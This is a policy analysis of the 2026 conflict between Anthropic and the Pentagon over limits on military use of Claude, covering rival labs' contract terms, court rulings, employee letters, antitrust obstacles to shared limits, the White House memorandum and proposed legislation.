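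The rivals' agreements may have mattered less than this account suggests. Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract on 9 January, more than six weeks before xAI's deal became public. He might have refused Anthropic's exceptions even if all three rivals had demanded the same ones.

Politics may also have decided the matter. In an internal memo, Amodei attributed the Pentagon's hostility partly to Anthropic's failure to support Trump, and O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported the charge that the company was being punished for not giving him "dictator-like praise". The U.S. District Court in California didn't go that far, but it found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic whatever its contract said. The court took this as a concession that the company would have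 been punished even if it had accepted the terms on 27 February. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused.

These explanations account better for the punishment than for the Pentagon's ability to stop using Claude. However angry officials were, they were fighting a war with software that ran on Claude. If xAI, OpenAI and Google had all insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to choose between accepting them, trying to compel a company to drop them, and managing with weaker models. It had used Claude under those exceptions for well over a year, which suggests that it could have tolerated them for longer, but because of the rivals' agreements it did not have to make that choice.

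A second objection is that the Pentagon wanted several suppliers anyway. It had given awards to four companies in July 2025, and Michael said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He argued that the leader in the field can change every month, so an exclusive supplier might fall behind. This is sensible purchasing policy, and it probably means that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would have reached the classified networks even if Anthropic had stayed.

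Anthropic lost its bargaining power because its competitors offered their models on looser terms, not simply because the Pentagon had several suppliers. If all four companies had kept the same two exceptions, the Pentagon could not have escaped either one by switching among them. Even OpenAI's March wording on surveillance, which may forbid much of what Anthropic wanted to forbid, gives Anthropic little help while the Pentagon can use Grok or Gemini instead.

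The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also influenced the other companies' agreements by showing them what could happen if they refused. Google made its decision two months later, so its agreement is partly a result of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. OpenAI had less time to react, but it too was negotiating while officials were openly threatening a competitor.

### What refusing cost

At first a refusal seemed to put only Anthropic's Pentagon work at risk, including an award worth up to $200 million over two years. The designation put much more of its revenue at risk. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. It estimated that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to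 estimate high because it was suing over the losses, but the government didn't rebut the estimate.

Some customers left without waiting for the courts. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Outside defence, one partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

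The courts have since divided over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of them, along with Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. Her final order still let the Pentagon choose another supplier instead of Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found it reasonable to designate a company that refused to allow these uses. In an opinion quoted by Reuters, it cited the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the evidence in California that Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model, though a model could still refuse a request during an operation.

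On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases aren't many to base a forecast on, and even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy Claude again.

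### Customers and staff

Outside defence, many people took Anthropic's side. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, reported that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300%, to almost four times their previous level, in the days after OpenAI announced its agreement, and that Claude overtook ChatGPT for a while as the most downloaded app in the United States. The share of users who left could still have been small, because very few people delete any particular app on a normal day. Download rankings also measure new interest, not how many customers stay or pay.

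Anthropic's overall finances are weak evidence of whether refusing helped the company. Government lawyers argued in court that its valuation had risen despite the measures. Lin replied that Anthropic was doing business as before because she had suspended the measures in March. Anthropic also launched Mythos in the same period, so a higher valuation or higher revenue wouldn't show that customers were rewarding its stance on the military.

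Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned over the deal on 7 March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisution were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Other employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March, in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Several technology trade associations also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. In the California case, such associations said their members feared similar treatment.

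The backlash helped the restrictions more than it helped Anthropic's position with the Pentagon. It helped push OpenAI into the March amendment, the only known case of a rival tightening its published terms after signing. In the illustration, angry customers and staff raise the probability that a company holds firm, because they make it harder to give way. But the pressure faded quickly. Two months later, Google's agreement attracted far less attention, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called "disappointing". A DeepMind researcher suggested to Nolan that Google was hoping people had "moved on and this is the new normal".

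## Attempts to set the same limits for every company

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with companies that asked for looser limits on military use, so the obvious remedy was for every company to ask for the same limits. In 2026, Sam Altman, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees, and a handful of senators were among those who tried to make that happen.

A limit on military use must meet three conditions to work as a common minimum. It must have the same content for every company, because otherwise the Pentagon can choose the loosest version. Someone must be able to enforce it when the Pentagon interprets it differently. It must also cover every supplier whose model is good enough for the work.

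Coverage is the hardest to achieve. By May, eight companies, including the start-up Reflection as well as much larger firms, had agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. A White House memorandum of June also lets national-security agencies adapt open-source models or build their own. Once an agency has its own copy of an open-source model, no supplier can object to how the agency uses it. A promise by all the leading companies would still leave a gap, though a small one as long as their models are clearly better than the alternatives.

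### Altman's request to the Pentagon

OpenAI says that it has Anthropic's two red lines plus a third, and that "several other frontier labs" generally share them. When Altman announced the deal on 27 February, he wrote, "We are asking the DoW to offer these same terms to all AI companies", as Fortune (2026) reported. He thought every company should be willing to accept them. OpenAI also asked the government to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

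Altman was asking the Pentagon to offer other AI companies OpenAI's contract terms, which are looser than OpenAI's own red lines. Those terms would not require a company to keep its model out of an autonomous drone swarm that the Pentagon had approved under its own policy. TheZvi wrote that they included "much or all" of the specific language Anthropic had just rejected. Altman may not have realised this. "I don't know the details of what they received," he said, according to The Decoder, adding that Anthropic should have accepted if it got the same offer.

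The request would have done more for enforcement. If every company had had the discretion that OpenAI claims over its own safeguards, Google would not have had to make its reported promise to adjust its filters. But the offer would have covered only companies that accepted it, and xAI, which had already agreed to all lawful uses, had no obvious reason to ask for limits.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have granted the request. On 2 March, while Altman was still pressing for Anthropic to get the same terms, an official told Axios that Anthropic had refused a "reasonable discussion" because of "personal vendettas". Emil Michael sent Anthropic revised language two days later, but it is unclear whether that language matched OpenAI's.

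The Pentagon also wanted uniform terms, but different ones. In February Michael told investors that the Pentagon had signed the 2025 contracts "without a lot of specificity" and was now talking to all four developers to get them onto the same baseline, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026). Given Hegseth's order the month before, that baseline was presumably permission for any lawful use.

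### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees of Google and OpenAI made the most direct appeal for common limits in an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* then reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* gives the highest count in the press, nearly a thousand. No outlet has published a final total.

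The signers asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". As the title suggests, the signers hoped to stop the Pentagon from playing the companies off against each other.

These demands were close to Anthropic's two restrictions, but requiring "human oversight" is looser than requiring a human decision. Someone who watches a weapon choose its own targets is arguably overseeing it. Google's contract later used wording similar to "human oversight". The employees could enforce a limit only by embarrassing their employers or leaving. They had some effect, because they were part of the public backlash that pushed OpenAI into its March amendment.

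The employees' letter was addressed to only two companies. It left out xAI, which had already signed a military agreement, and OpenAI signed one within hours of Anthropic's deadline. In April, Google's staff wrote a separate letter asking the company to refuse all classified work, so even the employees were no longer asking for the same limit.

### What competitors may agree

The Decoder argued that if Altman wanted common ground, OpenAI and Google would have done better to back Anthropic by insisting on the same limits. According to TheZvi, OpenAI thought antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms, so the two companies never discussed them. He is the only source for this account, which relies partly on private sources, but the antitrust worry is plausible.

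Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or rigging bids, as illegal regardless of their justification, and judge most others by their effect on competition. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to let the Pentagon use their models to analyse purchased data about Americans, they would be agreeing not to compete over something the Pentagon wants.

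Companies that agreed on shared limits might violate antitrust law even if their motives were good. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which wanted them for checking claims. The dentists argued that insurers would misjudge the X-rays and patients would get worse care. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it amounted to saying that customers who got what they wanted would use it unwisely. Anthropic's argument about surveillance has a similar form.

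*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned a boycott of a government customer. Lawyers whom Washington, D.C., paid to defend poor people refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They said better pay would protect their clients' right to a proper defence, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal.

AI developers would have a better case than those lawyers, who stood to gain from their boycott, because the developers would be giving up revenue and could still compete on price and quality. They could also argue that they were setting a safety standard, which courts often treat more leniently than a boycott. But no court is known to have ruled on such an agreement, and a company under threat from the Pentagon would be unlikely to want to be the first to test one in court.

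The law does allow a company to refuse a use on its own and to copy a competitor's published restriction, as long as the two haven't agreed to act together. Competitors may lobby jointly for a statute or a change in government policy, a right the Supreme Court upheld in 1961 for railroads campaigning against the trucking industry. They may also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, although this administration is unlikely to encourage one that restricts the Pentagon.

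Antitrust law therefore better explains why the companies didn't compare drafts than why their terms differ. Amodei published both of his restrictions the day before OpenAI signed, so OpenAI could have demanded the same two exceptions without speaking to Anthropic. OpenAI would have had more difficulty finding out which phrases in the secret drafts Anthropic's lawyers had rejected, and why.

### The working group and Google's "consensus"

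The government can give competitors a safer place to talk. On 2 March OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of leaders from the AI labs, the cloud providers and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. There is no public report that the group has met.

In principle, such a group could agree on a common minimum. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use against Anthropic, also allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. If the attorney general approves an agreement, participants get a defence against antitrust claims. But the Pentagon would have to want limits on its own conduct, and OpenAI's description of the group mentions only "ongoing dialogue" about AI capabilities, privacy and national security. It is also unclear whether Anthropic could have taken part, since Hegseth formally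 designated it a supply-chain risk the next day.

Google went further in a statement to Axios in April, describing the limits it supports on surveillance and autonomous weapons as a "private and public sector consensus", as if the companies and the government already agreed.

This is partly true. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject mass surveillance, and the Pentagon's spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in it. But the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about whether the term covers analyzing bought data. Google's consensus therefore fails all three tests, because the parties mean different things by it, nobody can enforce it, and at least one adequate supplier, xAI, is not known to have endorsed any such limit.

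### Whether OpenAI gave others a precedent

Critics think the rivals' agreements replaced firm prohibitions with limits that defer to existing law. TheZvi is confident that Anthropic's 2025 contract explicitly prohibited both uses and had no clause allowing all lawful uses. OpenAI's first terms mostly depended on other rules. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) quotes Altman's explanation that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". Google's reported wording is weaker still, and xAI has no known limits.

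The opposite reading is that the Pentagon set a precedent other companies could use. It had said publicly that no supplier could restrict a lawful use, but then accepted OpenAI's March wording on bought data, which on its face forbids something the law allows. TheZvi called the new language incompatible with the Pentagon's demand for unfettered access and its complaint about private companies setting policy. A company that negotiated later could show officials the wording they had accepted and ask for the same. OpenAI hoped for this, and wrote that its updates would "help create a pathway for other labs".

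Altman also said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm a fight that could have hurt the whole industry, according to Fortune (2026). One danger was that the government would nationalise an AI lab or force a company to hand over its technology on government terms. If he was right about that danger, a weak written limit might have been better than a confrontation that left the companies with none. The Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

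Google's agreement is the best available test of the argument that OpenAI's amendment set a precedent, because Google signed eight weeks later. The agreement doesn't support that argument. The reported text says only that the model "should not" be used for mass surveillance and doesn't mention bought data, so Google didn't get OpenAI's wording, even if its lawyers asked for it.

Google may not have tried to get OpenAI's wording, since it reportedly proposed the phrase about appropriate oversight itself. The Pentagon also needed OpenAI in early March more than it needed Google in late April, because in early March Claude was being phased out and Grok was the only other model under contract for classified work. The Pentagon is not obliged to give one supplier the terms it gave another. The comparison also relies on one unnamed person's account of Google's contract. OpenAI's wording could still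 help a later company, but no company is known to have used it successfully.

### The White House's common terms

In June the White House imposed the same restrictions on every supplier. The memorandum in which Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. It also bars companies from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

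Agencies must end their contracts with any company that repeatedly violates these policies, even if it is only a subcontractor. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes this as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products", but the text refers more narrowly to a company's ability to stop or change a system. A contract clause like Anthropic's does not by itself stop or change anything. Read literally, the memorandum is a bigger problem for OpenAI, whose safety stack is supposed to block requests and whose staff are supposed to update it. OpenAI could reply that refusing one request doesn't prevent use of the whole system, but the Pentagon can now cite a presidential order whenever it objects to a refusal.

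The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, points out that the fight with Anthropic was about who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. In its view, the memorandum settles control in the government's favor. On lawful use, the memorandum leaves weapons to the revised directive and rules out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which doesn't cover data that agencies may lawfully buy. A company couldn't enforce even that limit, because the memorandum states that it creates no rights against the government.

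Unlike the companies' efforts, these terms are the same for everyone, apply to every supplier, and can be enforced, since the government can cancel contracts. However, they set a maximum on what a company may restrict, while Altman and the employees wanted a minimum.

### Putting the limits into law

A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including an open-source model or one of its own. The companies' agreements allow only lawful uses, so a new prohibition would narrow all of them, including xAI's, without Congress having to reopen any contracts. Enforcement would still be difficult, since outsiders seldom learn about classified uses and few of them could sue. But a company that learned of a prohibited use could object that the Pentagon was breaking the law, which is a stronger position than citing the company's own policy.

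Of the 2026 bills, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act probably comes closest to Anthropic's restrictions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced it on 2 June. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to surveil Americans domestically or launch nuclear weapons, and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Democratic Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly made their own proposals, Kelly's with a House member. None of these bills is known to have passed either chamber.

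The limits have advanced further in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its 2027 draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's limits largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text. That gives the limits a better chance of passing than they would have in a separate bill with only Democratic sponsors.

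The Senate draft would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, including its review process and its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would make that phrase more precise by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, with a fail-safe that allows manual control. The weapon would have to give operators adequate data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would flatly prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

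As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft law doesn't require a person to approve each target. In the fictional case of the armed drones that fire without further approval, the Pentagon could comply by having an officer watch the drones and hold a switch that stops them, but Anthropic's restriction would still forbid the system. Even so, the draft would improve on the directive, because the Pentagon can't rewrite a statute. OpenAI might also benefit, since the new law could meet the condition in its weapons clause.

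In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a "five-second rule" that would guarantee the operator a few seconds for each decision. It warned that without that time, the operator could end up "rubber-stamping". The Arms Control Association lists no such minimum in the Senate draft. The draft depends on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work as intended, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

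The Senate draft's protections against surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. Even if Congress enacted the draft unchanged, a company that wanted to prevent its model from being used on purchased data would probably still need to prohibit that use in its contract.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It directs the department to update its policies on autonomous weapons and military AI and to consider many of the same issues, but sets few requirements itself. ARI complained that the House version failed to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons.

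Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* reports that by 15 October the full House had passed its version, but only the committee had approved one in the Senate. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust limits. No final text is publicly known. The two chambers have to agree on one, and then the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. If the House wording prevails, Congress will direct the Pentagon to update a directive that Trump has already ordered it to rewrite.
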